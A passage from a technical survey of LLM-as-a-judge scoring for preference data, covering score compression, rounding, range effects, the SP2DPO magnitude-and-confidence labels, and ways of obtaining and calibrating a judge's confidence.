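Judges tend to compress the scale towards the middle. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when models graded essays for traits such as grammar and cohesion, their scores varied less with essay quality than human raters' scores did. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines the same compression in clinical scoring, where mistakes at the extremes affect screening decisions most. If a judge shrank every gap by the same factor, a developer could restore the gaps by multiplying them by a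 constant. Uneven compression does more damage because it changes which gaps look large.

Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to problems in mathematics, science, coding, chat and instruction-following. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave a 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. If two responses each had that chance of a 5 independently, both would get a 5 in 62% of pairs, leaving a gap of zero.

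Rounding distorts the gaps between scores. Gondara and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 UltraFeedback responses in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five. If a judge rounds to the nearest five, responses that should score 83 and 87 both get 85, so a gap of 4 disappears. Responses that should score 82 and 83 get 80 and 85, so a gap of 1 becomes 5.

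Judges also tend to give certain scores more than others, and these scores differ between models. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge that tends to give 4. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) prompted models for random numbers within the scoring range, with nothing to grade. Llama tended to produce the highest scores, Gemma the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral often produced 1. These tendencies changed with the range and the task described in the prompt, so a correction developed for one task may not work for another.

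Gondara and colleagues measured each scale's effective resolution by calculating how many equally common values would produce the same rate of ties. The result was 7 to 10 values for the scale from 0 to 100, and 3 to 4 for the scale from 1 to 5. The finer scale therefore has two to three times the resolution of the coarser one, although it has about twenty times as many values. Two or more responses still tied for the top score on 40% to 47% of prompts with the scale from 0 to 100, compared with 60% to 66% with the scale from 1 to 5.

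The finer scale also agreed more closely with GPT-4's original scores on which response to a prompt was best. But when Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate the top-scoring responses under each format, no format led to reliably better models than another, though selected responses often beat randomly chosen ones. The experiment could have missed differences of a few percentage points, and it did not involve preference pairs.

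Comparing items can restore some of the spread lost when they are scored separately. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu et al., 2026) found that separate scores bunched together on carefully selected training data, where most documents are good. It instead had a judge compare each document with seven others, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results and divided the fitted scores into five levels. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) also consistently got better ratings from fitted comparisons than from having the model rate each option directly. The fitted scores are continuous, but they still measure how reliably one item beats another rather than how much better it is.

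Another option is to keep the ratings ordinal and avoid subtraction. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every rating and calculates the chance that one response's rating exceeds the other's. Suppose the preferred response has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, while the dispreferred one is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4. The preferred response then has the higher rating with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 70%. Renaming the top rating from 5 to 50 would not change this figure but would greatly increase the difference between the average ratings. However, the result is again a probability and doesn't measure the size of the difference.

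### Which range agrees best with people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three ranges: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B) scored the same 150 items on every range, with 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Both groups could give fractional scores on every range, so the experiment tested the effect of the range and not of the number of available levels.

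Li and colleagues measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation coefficient. It equals 1 when the scores are identical, and falls if the two sets of scores rank the items differently or if one set is consistently higher.

| Benchmark | What raters assess | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
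| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The range from 0 to 5 did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Its lead over 0 to 100 is small, and with only 25 items per benchmark, some of the differences may be due to chance. The 0 to 5 range was best for GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek and tied for first for Llama, but it did worse than 0 to 100 for Gemini and Mistral. On MT-Bench, whose chat answers most resemble preference data, 0 to 10 did best.

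The pooled figures also make the models look more reliable than they are on open-ended tasks. On the 0–5 scale, agreement among the six models was 0.944 over all items but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval, while agreement within the human panel stayed at about 0.9 on both. A mixture of toxic and harmless statements is easier to spread over a scale than competent answers to the same question, which are much closer together.

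The raters in this study scored one item at a time, not the gap between two responses, and a range that suits single scores may not suit gaps. A judge that scores every response one point too high agrees poorly with people by this measure, but its gaps are exactly right because the extra point cancels. Random errors add up instead. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. When the true gap is half a point, an error of that size will fairly often reverse which response scores higher.

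### A direct number from 0 to 1

A judge that sees both responses can also rate the gap between them with a single number, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the largest possible difference. He et al. have their teacher models assign a magnitude directly, along with a category and a confidence. This avoids subtracting one noisy score from another, and 0 has a clear meaning. But a gap of 0.8 is twice a gap of 0.4 only if the judge uses the range evenly, and 1 has no fixed meaning unless the prompt describes the largest possible difference.

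The best evidence on such ranges again comes from scoring single responses. Kim and colleagues kept the answers, criteria and judge fixed, changed only the numerical range in the prompt, and converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Even after conversion, the range affected the scores. The average was lower with a range of 0 to 1 than with 0 to 5 on all six benchmarks, by between 0.5 and 4.4 points. Some individual scores changed more. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, 28% of the scores moved by more than 10 points.

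The most extreme cases arise because the judge favours certain numbers. When the range ran from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of evaluations, apparently because 7 is a round number near the top. A 7.0 on that range converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent response helped a great deal where answers are clearly right or wrong. The share of converted scores more than 10 points away from their value on the 0 to 5 scale dropped from 65% to 3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, but only from 97% to 72% on Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts.

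This is one form of scale drift, in which the same number comes to stand for a different amount. The language of the instructions can also cause drift. With the range 0.74 to 1.48, scores for coding answers moved by more than 10 points in 19% of cases under English instructions and 47% under Korean ones. The effect varied even more between judges, as the same change of range on science and mathematics questions moved 5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points and 99% of those from the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

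A developer who changes the judge, the prompt's language or the range partway through a dataset may therefore collect magnitudes that look alike but aren't comparable. Kim and colleagues did not track a judge over time, so their results don't show whether a scale also drifts during a long labelling run or after a model update. They also don't show whether judgments about pairs are equally sensitive to the judge, language and range.

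### Preferences over preferences

Annotators can compare gaps without assigning numbers by choosing which of two pairs has the larger gap. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) gives an annotator two complete preference pairs, usually with different prompts, and asks which preference is stronger. The answers are ordinal, but they order the gaps and not just the responses. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the ranking doesn't show whether B is closer to A or to C, but an annotator who judges the gap between A and B to be larger than the gap between B and C has placed B closer to C.

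To use such a verdict in training, Chittepu and colleagues take the student's current gap on the weaker pair, measured as beta times the log-ratio gap, and use it as the margin for the stronger pair. The training step adjusts the student only on the stronger pair. The margins made training unstable at first, so Chittepu and colleagues limit them to between 0 and 10 and compute them with a slowly updated copy of the student.

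The choice of comparisons therefore has a large effect. Chittepu and colleagues built about 120,000 comparisons from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs in two ways. In iterative sampling, every pair serves as the stronger one twice, against two weaker pairs. In random sampling, the annotator compares two pairs drawn at random. Each pair appears four times on average, but a pair at the 90th percentile of gap size is the stronger one in about 3.6 of those comparisons, and a pair at the 10th percentile in only 0.4. Random sampling thus trains the student mostly on pairs with large gaps, much as a weighted loss would.

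The first set of verdicts came from UltraFeedback's scores. The pair with the larger score difference counted as stronger, and training did not use the scores in any other way. For the second set, Chittepu and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs, matched them at random and asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict and a short reason. They dropped the 7.9% of comparisons that GPT-4.1 called ties. On the rest, its verdicts agreed with the order of the score differences 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither set of verdicts came from humans, so the disagreements could be due to errors in GPT-4.1's verdicts, in GPT-4's earlier UltraFeedback scores or in both.

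Some of the disagreement may also come from the prompt. It defines a strong preference as one with "a large discrepancy between the chosen and rejected responses", and a weak one as a pair of very similar responses. Its example of a strong preference is a request for a poem about dogs where the rejected poem is about cats. The wording mixes how much the responses differ in meaning with how much they differ in quality, so a judge that followed it literally would call the preference in the dose pair weak.

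Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on both sets of labels and compared the results with four baselines: plain DPO, DPO with a fixed margin of 1, DPO with the score difference as the margin, and DPO with each pair's loss multiplied by the score difference. In the table, "against DPO" is the share of prompts on which UltraRM, a reward model, scored the student's response above plain DPO's. "AlpacaEval" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a model.

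| Training method | Against DPO, verdicts from scores | AlpacaEval, verdicts from scores | Against DPO, verdicts from GPT-4.1 | AlpacaEval, verdicts from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 11.7% | – | 7.7% |
| Fixed margin | 54.9% | 11.7% | 53.1% | 8.4% |
| Score difference as margin | 61.3% | 12.4% | 56.9% | 10.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 53.7% | 11.0% | 50.7% | 8.1% |
| Iterative comparisons | 57.8% | 12.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
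| Random comparisons | 62.4% | 14.2% | 62.2% | 11.1% |

The baselines in the last two columns trained on the same 5,000 pairs, but without GPT-4.1's verdicts. Where they needed the size of the difference, they used UltraFeedback's scores.

Random comparisons scored highest in every column. When the verdicts came from scores, their lead over the score margin in the UltraRM test was within the margin of error. They also beat the score margin when judged by an independent reward model, 64.3% to 62.8%, and in tests with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison method takes twice as many training steps, but giving the baselines a second pass over the data brought none of them above 59.5% in the UltraRM test.

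Iterative comparisons did best at a different task, telling the preferred response from the dispreferred one in held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The student trained with them was right 80.0% of the time, against 71.2% for plain DPO and 71.1% for random comparisons. The advantage probably has little to do with the labels, because it remained when Chittepu and colleagues replaced every verdict with a coin flip. They attribute it to the sampling, which gives weak pairs more training than random sampling does. With GPT-4.1's verdicts, random comparisons did about as well at this task as plain DPO (63.0% against 62.8%).

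Coin-flip verdicts lowered the win rates of both variants, which suggests that the verdicts matter for the quality of the responses. But in a second noise test, Chittepu and colleagues made errors more likely when two gaps were of similar size, and win rates held steady or rose slightly even at the highest noise level. At that level, if the gaps were measured in UltraFeedback points, verdicts on two gaps that differed by 2 points would have been right only 53% of the time. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the moving margins rather than from accurate verdicts about which gap is larger.

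The result with GPT-4.1 also doesn't isolate the advantage of comparing over scoring, because the score margin came from GPT-4's older ratings, so both the annotator and the question changed. A cleaner test would ask GPT-4.1 for a verbal grade or a number for each of the same 5,000 pairs. That would also take less compute, since grading each pair once requires reading 10,000 responses, compared with 40,000 for 10,000 comparisons between pairs.

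## Labels that combine category, magnitude and confidence

A label that gives only the size of a difference omits what kind of difference it is and whether the judge agrees with the dataset about which response is better. In early 2026, He et al., at a joint laboratory of Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, designed a label that covers all three for a method they call SP2DPO (Semantic Per-Pair DPO). For each pair, a teacher model names the dominant kind of difference and gives two numbers from 0 to 1, one for magnitude and one for confidence. A fixed formula turns the two numbers into a beta for that pair, whereas ordinary DPO uses a single beta for the whole dataset.

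### The categories and their order

The teacher chooses from six categories, which He and colleagues rank in strict order of priority.

| Priority | Category | What is wrong with the dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | It is harmful or illegal, where the preferred one refuses or redirects |
| 2 | Factuality | It contains false or invented claims |
| 3 | Instruction | It breaks an explicit constraint, such as a format or length limit |
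| 4 | Reasoning | Its argument is invalid or incoherent |
| 5 | Helpfulness | It is less clear, complete or usable |
| 6 | Style | Its tone, length or polish is worse, but the content is much the same |

The teacher must pick exactly one category. If a pair differs in several ways, the teacher should choose the applicable category that is highest on the list. He et al. argue that errors in the upper categories generalize more broadly and are harder to unlearn.

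However, in the prompts they also define the category as the one in which the difference is "most pronounced", which can conflict with the priority order. Suppose someone asks for a three-sentence summary of a biography. The preferred response complies, while the dispreferred one runs to twelve paragraphs and gets one date wrong by a year. The priority order makes this a factuality pair, but the definition makes it an instruction pair. The teacher measures magnitude along the chosen category, and a date that is off by a year is a much smaller failure than twelve paragraphs in place of three sentences. A teacher that followed the priority order could therefore report a smaller magnitude than it would have if the date had been right.

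The categories also overlap. In the longer definitions, factuality includes "invalid conclusions" and reasoning includes the validity of inferences, so a teacher could assign a faulty deduction to either.

### Three prompts with different definitions

He et al. wrote three versions of the instructions so that the result would depend less on the wording of any one. Each version gives the teacher a different role and defines the two numbers differently.

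| Role of the teacher | Magnitude | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious auditor of the dataset | How large the semantic difference is along the category | How reliable and well defined the gap is, including whether the preference is objectively justified |
| Estimator of the learning signal | How much the student could learn from the preference | How reliable the judgment about the gap is |
| Direct comparator | How far apart the two responses are along the category | How sure the teacher is that the gap is real and the winner objectively better |

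The first and third prompts define magnitude similarly, but learning signal is a different quantity. How much a student model learns from a pair depends on how it already responds, and the teacher has no information about the student. For example, a student that already gives the right dose learns nothing from a pair that corrects a dangerous one.

Under the second prompt, the teacher should also report a low magnitude if a slight improvement to the losing response would probably reverse the preference. This counterfactual check works well for two responses of nearly equal quality. But if "slight" refers to the amount of text changed, the check fails for the two paracetamol answers that differ only in the dose, because changing one digit would remove the whole difference.

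All three prompts include the instruction to assess magnitude and confidence independently, but some of their other rules tie the two together. In the first prompt, the teacher must assign low values to both if it cannot give an objective reason for preferring the winner. In the third, it should use low values when both responses are reasonable or the difference is mostly stylistic. Following these rules will therefore make the magnitude and confidence scores rise and fall together, even where the teacher could have judged them separately.

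The teacher returns only the three fields, with no explanation. He et al. ban rationales because they expect free text to add variance and a bias towards verbosity. A limit of 64 tokens per answer also keeps the labelling cheap and the output easy to process. Without rationales, nobody can check why a teacher gave a particular number, so He et al. suggest collecting them with a separate prompt when an audit requires them.

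The prompts also do not ask for a beta, since that would mix a judgment about the responses with a decision about training, and might lead the teacher to game the scale. Yet the first two prompts explain that training enforces a preference more strongly when the gap is large and reliable, so the teacher can still reduce a pair's influence by lowering the magnitude or the confidence.

### Nine labels for each pair

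The teachers were Qwen-Max from Alibaba, GPT-5-mini from OpenAI and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Each labelled every pair with all three prompts, so each pair has nine labels.

He and colleagues started with 61,135 pairs from binarized UltraFeedback. They removed 112 that were duplicates or had empty fields, and another 1,063 for which timeouts, malformed answers, the providers' content filters and other problems prevented them from getting a complete set of labels. That left 59,960 pairs and about 540,000 labels. If the filters mostly blocked harmful text, the safety pairs were disproportionately likely to be dropped.

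To get from nine labels to one beta, He and colleagues first multiply the two numbers in each label:

effective gap = magnitude × confidence

For each teacher, they take the median of the effective gaps from the three prompts and convert it:

beta = 0.03 + 0.27 × effective gap

The beta for the pair is the mean of the three teachers' betas. It always lies between 0.03 and 0.3, a range that includes the common setting of 0.1. When both numbers are 0.5, the effective gap is 0.25 and beta is 0.0975, close to that common setting.

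One of the printed examples begins with the request "Show me an image of a dog". Both responses explain that a language model cannot do this and recommend an image search. The preferred one names Google Images and Unsplash, and the other names Google, Bing and Unsplash. The teachers gave these scores, with magnitude first and confidence second:

| Teacher | Auditor prompt | Learning-signal prompt | Comparator prompt | Median effective gap | Beta |
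|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.080 | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.240 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.0786 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.072 | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | 0.12 × 0.72 = 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.0494 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.070 | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.070 | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120 | 0.070 | 0.0489 |

The mean of the last column is 0.059.

In another example, a student named Erin wants a solution with a pH as close to zero as possible, and the question is whether she should increase or decrease the acidity. The prompt includes the rule that more acidic solutions have a pH closer to 0. The preferred response is to increase it, and the dispreferred response is to decrease it. Qwen-Max and Gemini gave this pair the maximum on both numbers with every labeling prompt, so their betas are 0.3. GPT-5-mini's effective gaps were 0.98, 0.81 and 0.931. Their median, 0.931, gives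 a beta of 0.281, and the mean beta for the three teachers is 0.294.

At the start of training, a pair's influence on the student is proportional to its beta, so the pH pair has about five times as much influence as the dog pair. That seems right. A measure of wording would have reversed the order, because the two pH answers differ by only one crucial word, while the two dog answers give the same advice in different words. At least on these two pairs, the teachers' labels reflected differences in quality rather than wording.

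The median protects the result from a single odd score. He and colleagues give the example of effective gaps of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.9, which have a mean of 0.34 and a median of 0.06. This helps if the outlier is a mistake, but the median would also discard a correct outlier. Because the three prompts contain partly different questions, the 0.9 might come from the only prompt under which the teacher detected a dangerous sentence. He and colleagues describe ways to measure such disagreement and to lower beta where it is large, but they did not test them.

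### Category does not enter beta

The formula uses only magnitude and confidence. He and colleagues record the category for auditing and analysis. They combine the nine category labels by majority vote and break ties with the priority order. Their six printed examples, one for each category, rank as follows.

| Request | Category | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| How Erin can bring the pH closer to zero | Factuality | 0.294 |
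| Whether palak paneer is a main course, dessert or snack | Instruction | 0.291 |
| Where to find a turkey vulture to ride | Safety | 0.257 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | Reasoning | 0.189 |
| Rewriting a sentence about a job candidate | Style | 0.067 |
| An image of a dog | Helpfulness | 0.059 |

The safety pair comes third, although safety has the highest priority. Its dispreferred response suggests parks where visitors can watch turkey vultures "and even ride them", while the preferred response warns that riding a vulture is dangerous and that harming one is illegal. In the palak paneer pair, the dispreferred response talks about maize instead of classifying the dish. That response fails completely but is harmless, yet the pair gets a higher beta than the vulture pair.

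This may be acceptable for these particular pairs, because few people are likely to try riding a vulture. But a developer who reads that safety has strict priority could easily assume that safety failures will count for more in training, which the formula does not ensure. The category can affect beta only indirectly, by changing what the teacher measures as the magnitude. He et al. suggest that later versions could give each category its own range, with a higher maximum for safety or factuality than for style.

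### What the product hides

He and colleagues ask for magnitude and confidence separately so that size and reliability are not combined into a single score, but multiplying the two before training combines them anyway. For example, a magnitude of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.2 gives the same effective gap (0.18) and beta (0.079) as a magnitude of 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9.

The first set of numbers would suit the paracetamol pair if the dataset had mistakenly marked the 9-gram answer as preferred. The teacher would rate the difference as very large but assign low confidence to the direction. The second set would suit the typo pair, which can safely be used to make a small change to the student. The paracetamol pair needs to be reviewed by a person or have its label reversed, because even a small change would move the student towards recommending an overdose.

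Whether the product makes sense depends on what the teacher doubts. Write m for the magnitude and c for the confidence. Suppose first that the teacher doubts whether there is any difference: with probability c the preferred response is better by m, and otherwise the two are equally good. The expected difference is then m × c, exactly the effective gap. Now suppose that the teacher is sure of the difference but not of its direction. With probability c the preferred response is better by m, and otherwise it is worse by m. The expected difference becomes:

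c × m − (1 − c) × m = (2c − 1) × m

For m = 0.9 and c = 0.2, this is −0.54, a substantial difference in favour of the response marked as dispreferred. At c = 0.5, when the teacher rates the two responses as equally likely to be better, it is 0, while the product m × c is still 0.45. SP2DPO cannot represent a negative gap. Even at zero confidence, beta is 0.03, so training still pushes the student towards the response marked as preferred, only more weakly.

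The confidence field covers doubt about which response is better and doubt about the size of the gap. A teacher can be quite sure that two responses are almost equally good without being able to tell which is better. The field's meaning also depends on the prompt. In the first and third prompts, the teacher has to consider whether the winner is objectively better. In the second, it mainly rates its confidence in its own judgment of the gap, although it should also lower the number for ambiguity, subjectivity or a possible label error.

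The scores for the style pair suggest that this distinction matters. The request was to rewrite the sentence "The candidate is a highly motivated individual", and both responses are acceptable. GPT-5-mini reported a confidence of 0.25 with the first prompt, 0.7 with the second and 0.25 with the third. Qwen-Max reported 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6. Both models were also most confident with the second prompt on the dog pair. Gemini showed no such pattern on either pair, and two pairs are weak evidence, but the GPT-5-mini and Qwen-Max scores are what one would expect if those models were answering the question as worded.

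Across the 54 labels in all six examples, every magnitude above 0.5 came with a confidence of at least 0.7. He and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, so the full dataset may look different. But if magnitude and confidence nearly always rise together, confidence adds little information. The experiments don't settle this, because He and colleagues varied the teachers and the prompts but always used the product. Training one student on magnitude alone and another on the product would show whether confidence contributes anything.

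*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 that represents only doubt about which response is better. A weight of 1 applies the label in full, 0.5 removes the pair's effect on training, and 0 reverses the label. A weight of 0.2 is therefore evidence that the dataset has the pair backwards, whereas a confidence of 0.2 in SP2DPO only weakens the preference for the marked winner.

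Luo and colleagues derive these weights from the student rather than from a teacher. They first train the student with ordinary DPO and then look for labels that conflict with it. Most labels keep a weight of exactly 1. Labels that conflict strongly with the student get lower weights. The weight can fall to 0 for those that conflict most, and training then pushes the student in the opposite direction from the label.

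Luo and colleagues derive a limit on this approach. If half of all labels are flipped and the true Bradley-Terry scores are known, the best possible test of whether a single binary label is flipped is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the absolute score difference. This is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. On close pairs, then, even the best student cannot reliably tell from a single label whether it was flipped. A teacher that reads both responses has more information, provided that it judges independently which is better.

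### Telling the teacher which response won

SP2DPO makes it harder for the teacher to judge independently which response is better. The prompt always shows the preferred response first, under the heading "Winner Response (preferred in the dataset)", and the other second, as the loser. A model that tends to defer to a stated answer, or to favour whichever response comes first, will be biased towards the dataset's choice on every pair. The teacher can report low confidence if it disagrees with the dataset, but it never has to choose the better response itself.

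In the reasoning example, the prompt asks whether "award_winner is beginning organization" entails "award_winner is starting organization". Beginning an organization means the same as starting one, so the answer seems to be yes, but both responses answer no.

The preferred response makes up a different second statement, that the award winner is a journalist, and explains that this does not follow from the first. The dispreferred response compares the two statements the user supplied but claims that "beginning" and "starting" have slightly different connotations. In the preferred response's favour, the prompt labels both statements "sentence1", so it could have taken the second to be missing, and its reasoning about the invented statement is valid. But a reader could just as reasonably prefer the response that kept to the question. The direction of the preference is debatable at best, and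 He and colleagues ask for low confidence in such cases.

The teachers' confidence was high instead. With all three prompts, Qwen-Max and GPT-5-mini gave 0.9 and Gemini gave 0.7. Most magnitudes were between 0.6 and 0.8. The resulting beta of 0.189 is nearly twice the usual setting and more than three times the dog pair's. He and colleagues present the pair as a typical medium-sized gap and do not comment on the answers.

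This interpretation rests on one printed example, which cannot show how often such labels occur. The teachers may have deferred to the word "winner", graded the validity of the argument without checking whether it addressed the question, or missed the error because they were not given space to work out the answer before scoring. With rationales, one could tell these explanations apart. The ensemble did not help here because a median and a mean cannot remove an error that all nine labels share.

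Swapping the two headings on a sample of pairs would test whether the teacher defers to them. A teacher that bases its confidence on the responses should report low confidence when the worse response appears under the winner's heading. If its confidence stays at 0.9, the number mostly reflects the heading. A better design would hide the dataset's choice, show the responses in random order, and ask the teacher which is better and by how much. This takes no more calls than the current scheme. The labels would then show where the teacher disagrees with the dataset, and a developer could drop, reverse or inspect those pairs.

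### Evidence from people and later work

He and colleagues leave comparing their gap labels with human judgments to future work, and they acknowledge that ensembling cannot guarantee correct labels. Their evidence comes from the students they trained. Students trained with betas from all nine labels performed almost as well as those trained with a well-chosen single beta, but not better.

As of early December 2026, no later study appears to have reused or tested the scheme. He and colleagues promised to release their code and labels, but these do not seem to be public. The planned file lists every magnitude and confidence score separately, so other researchers could use it to replace the product with a different formula, or to count how often a large magnitude comes with low confidence, without paying for another 540,000 labels.

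Several related methods from 2026 use a single quantity where SP2DPO has three fields. *GapPO* weights each pair by the gap between the two responses' quality scores, so a pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 counts for more than one scored 3.2 and 2.9. It has no separate term for doubt about the scores. *Mind the Gap* introduces a form of DPO that sets the margin by which the preferred response must win according to how far apart the responses are in meaning. This is meant to keep training stable on nearly synonymous pairs. The dog pair would get a small margin. The pH pair probably would too if an embedding model supplied the distance, although SP2DPO gives it almost the highest possible beta.

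*S-SPPO* addresses a problem in self-play, in which a model generates several answers to a prompt and learns from a judge's comparisons between them. Judges confidently pick a winner even when two answers mean the same thing, so *S-SPPO* imposes a tie in those cases. The two answers in the dog pair mean nearly the same thing, but SP2DPO has no label for a tie. However small the teachers judge the gap to be, the student still learns that recommending Google Images and Unsplash is better than recommending Google, Bing and Unsplash.

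## How a judge's confidence is obtained and how accurate it is

SP2DPO uses a confidence number that the teacher writes in its answer. A developer can also compute confidence from the judge's probabilities for the verdict, from repeated comparisons of the same pair, or from the judge's internal activations. These methods can give very different numbers for the same verdict, so it matters which one produced the label and how it was checked.

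### Five ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to obtain a judge's confidence is to ask for it. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) added a sentence to an ordinary comparison prompt that asked the judge for a score from 0.0 ("total guess") to 1.0 ("absolute certainty"). In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked for the probability that response A is better than response B. The second question has a clearer answer, because a judge that followed the first instruction literally would report 0 for a total guess, even though a guess between two responses has a 50% chance of being right.

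A developer can get a judge's confidence from its token probabilities without asking it an extra question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. If the judge must answer with a bare "A" or "B", the developer reads the logits of those two tokens and takes the sigmoid of their difference. With logits of 14 for "A" and 12 for "B", the probability of A is sigmoid(2), or 88%. This method only works if the model's provider makes these numbers available. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI returns them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations, that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

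Repeated sampling works with any model. The judge compares the same pair several times, at a setting that lets its output vary, and the confidence is the share of runs that agree with the majority verdict. With five runs, the confidence can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called simulated annotators, in which each run starts with a few preferences from a different annotator, so that the runs imitate a panel of people.

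The judge can also compare the pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. The crude version of this method only checks whether the same response wins both times. Badshah and colleagues average the probabilities instead. If the judge gives a response 88% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 59%. They then convert the average, p, into an uncertainty score, the entropy:

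entropy = −[p × log p + (1 − p) × log(1 − p)]

The entropy peaks at 0.69 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.20 when p = 0.95. The 59% verdict has an entropy of 0.68, so the method treats it as almost a coin flip, even though the judge's confidence appeared fairly high with the responses in the first order.

A probe estimates the judge's confidence from its activations, or hidden states. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) record the activations at the last token of the judge's answer and fit a linear formula that predicts whether the verdict is right. The fit minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If verdicts with similar activations are right 70% of the time, the best prediction for them is 0.7. This method requires labelled pairs to fit the formula and access to the judge's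 activations.

### Calibration error

A judge is calibrated if its verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure how poorly calibrated a judge is, researchers sort its verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right. The table shows invented data for a judge with 200 verdicts.

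| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average of the bins' errors, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. Here it is (20 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.05 + 120 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.14. The unweighted average would be lower, at 0.10, because the bin with the largest error also has the most verdicts.

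This judge is right 72% of the time overall. If it had reported 0.72 for every verdict, its calibration error would have been 0, but its confidence would have been useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant confidence gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The judge in the table gets 0.55, barely better than a constant.

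Which measure matters depends on how the confidence is used. A soft label needs good calibration because training treats it as a probability. To discard the least reliable pairs, a developer only needs confidence scores that rank the pairs correctly by reliability.

### Soft labels in the first machine-labelled data

Lee and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both used token probabilities as soft labels to train their reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a soft label of 0.6 corresponds to a score difference of 0.4, and a label of 0.99 to a difference of 4.6, so overconfident labels produce extreme rewards. To measure agreement with people, Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to a winner, which tests whether the judge and the human preferred the same response but not whether the judge's confidence was calibrated. For summaries, they also kept only the pairs on which the human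 annotator was highly confident.

Bai and colleagues checked the calibration of a pretrained model used as a judge that answered immediately, and found its probabilities reasonably accurate on a set of test questions. The judge that reasoned in writing was a model that had already gone through preference training. Its probabilities were extreme because the reasoning usually named the option the judge was about to choose, and the next token repeated that conclusion whether or not it was correct.

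Limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent worked better than limiting them to between 20 and 80 percent, which helped only slightly. But if nearly all the raw values are close to 0 or 100 percent, nearly all the limited ones are exactly 40 or 60 percent, so the limit lowers the judge's confidence without distinguishing clear cases from close calls. Bai and colleagues note that proper soft labels would have required several samples of reasoning for each pair.

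### Stated numbers against token probabilities

In March 2026, Landesberg compared the two sources on 490 pairs of chatbot answers, using the dataset's reference scores to decide which answer was better. Each row of the table covers one range of the judge's probability that A is better.

| Range | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Stated: error | Token: average | Token: A was better | Token: error |
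|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
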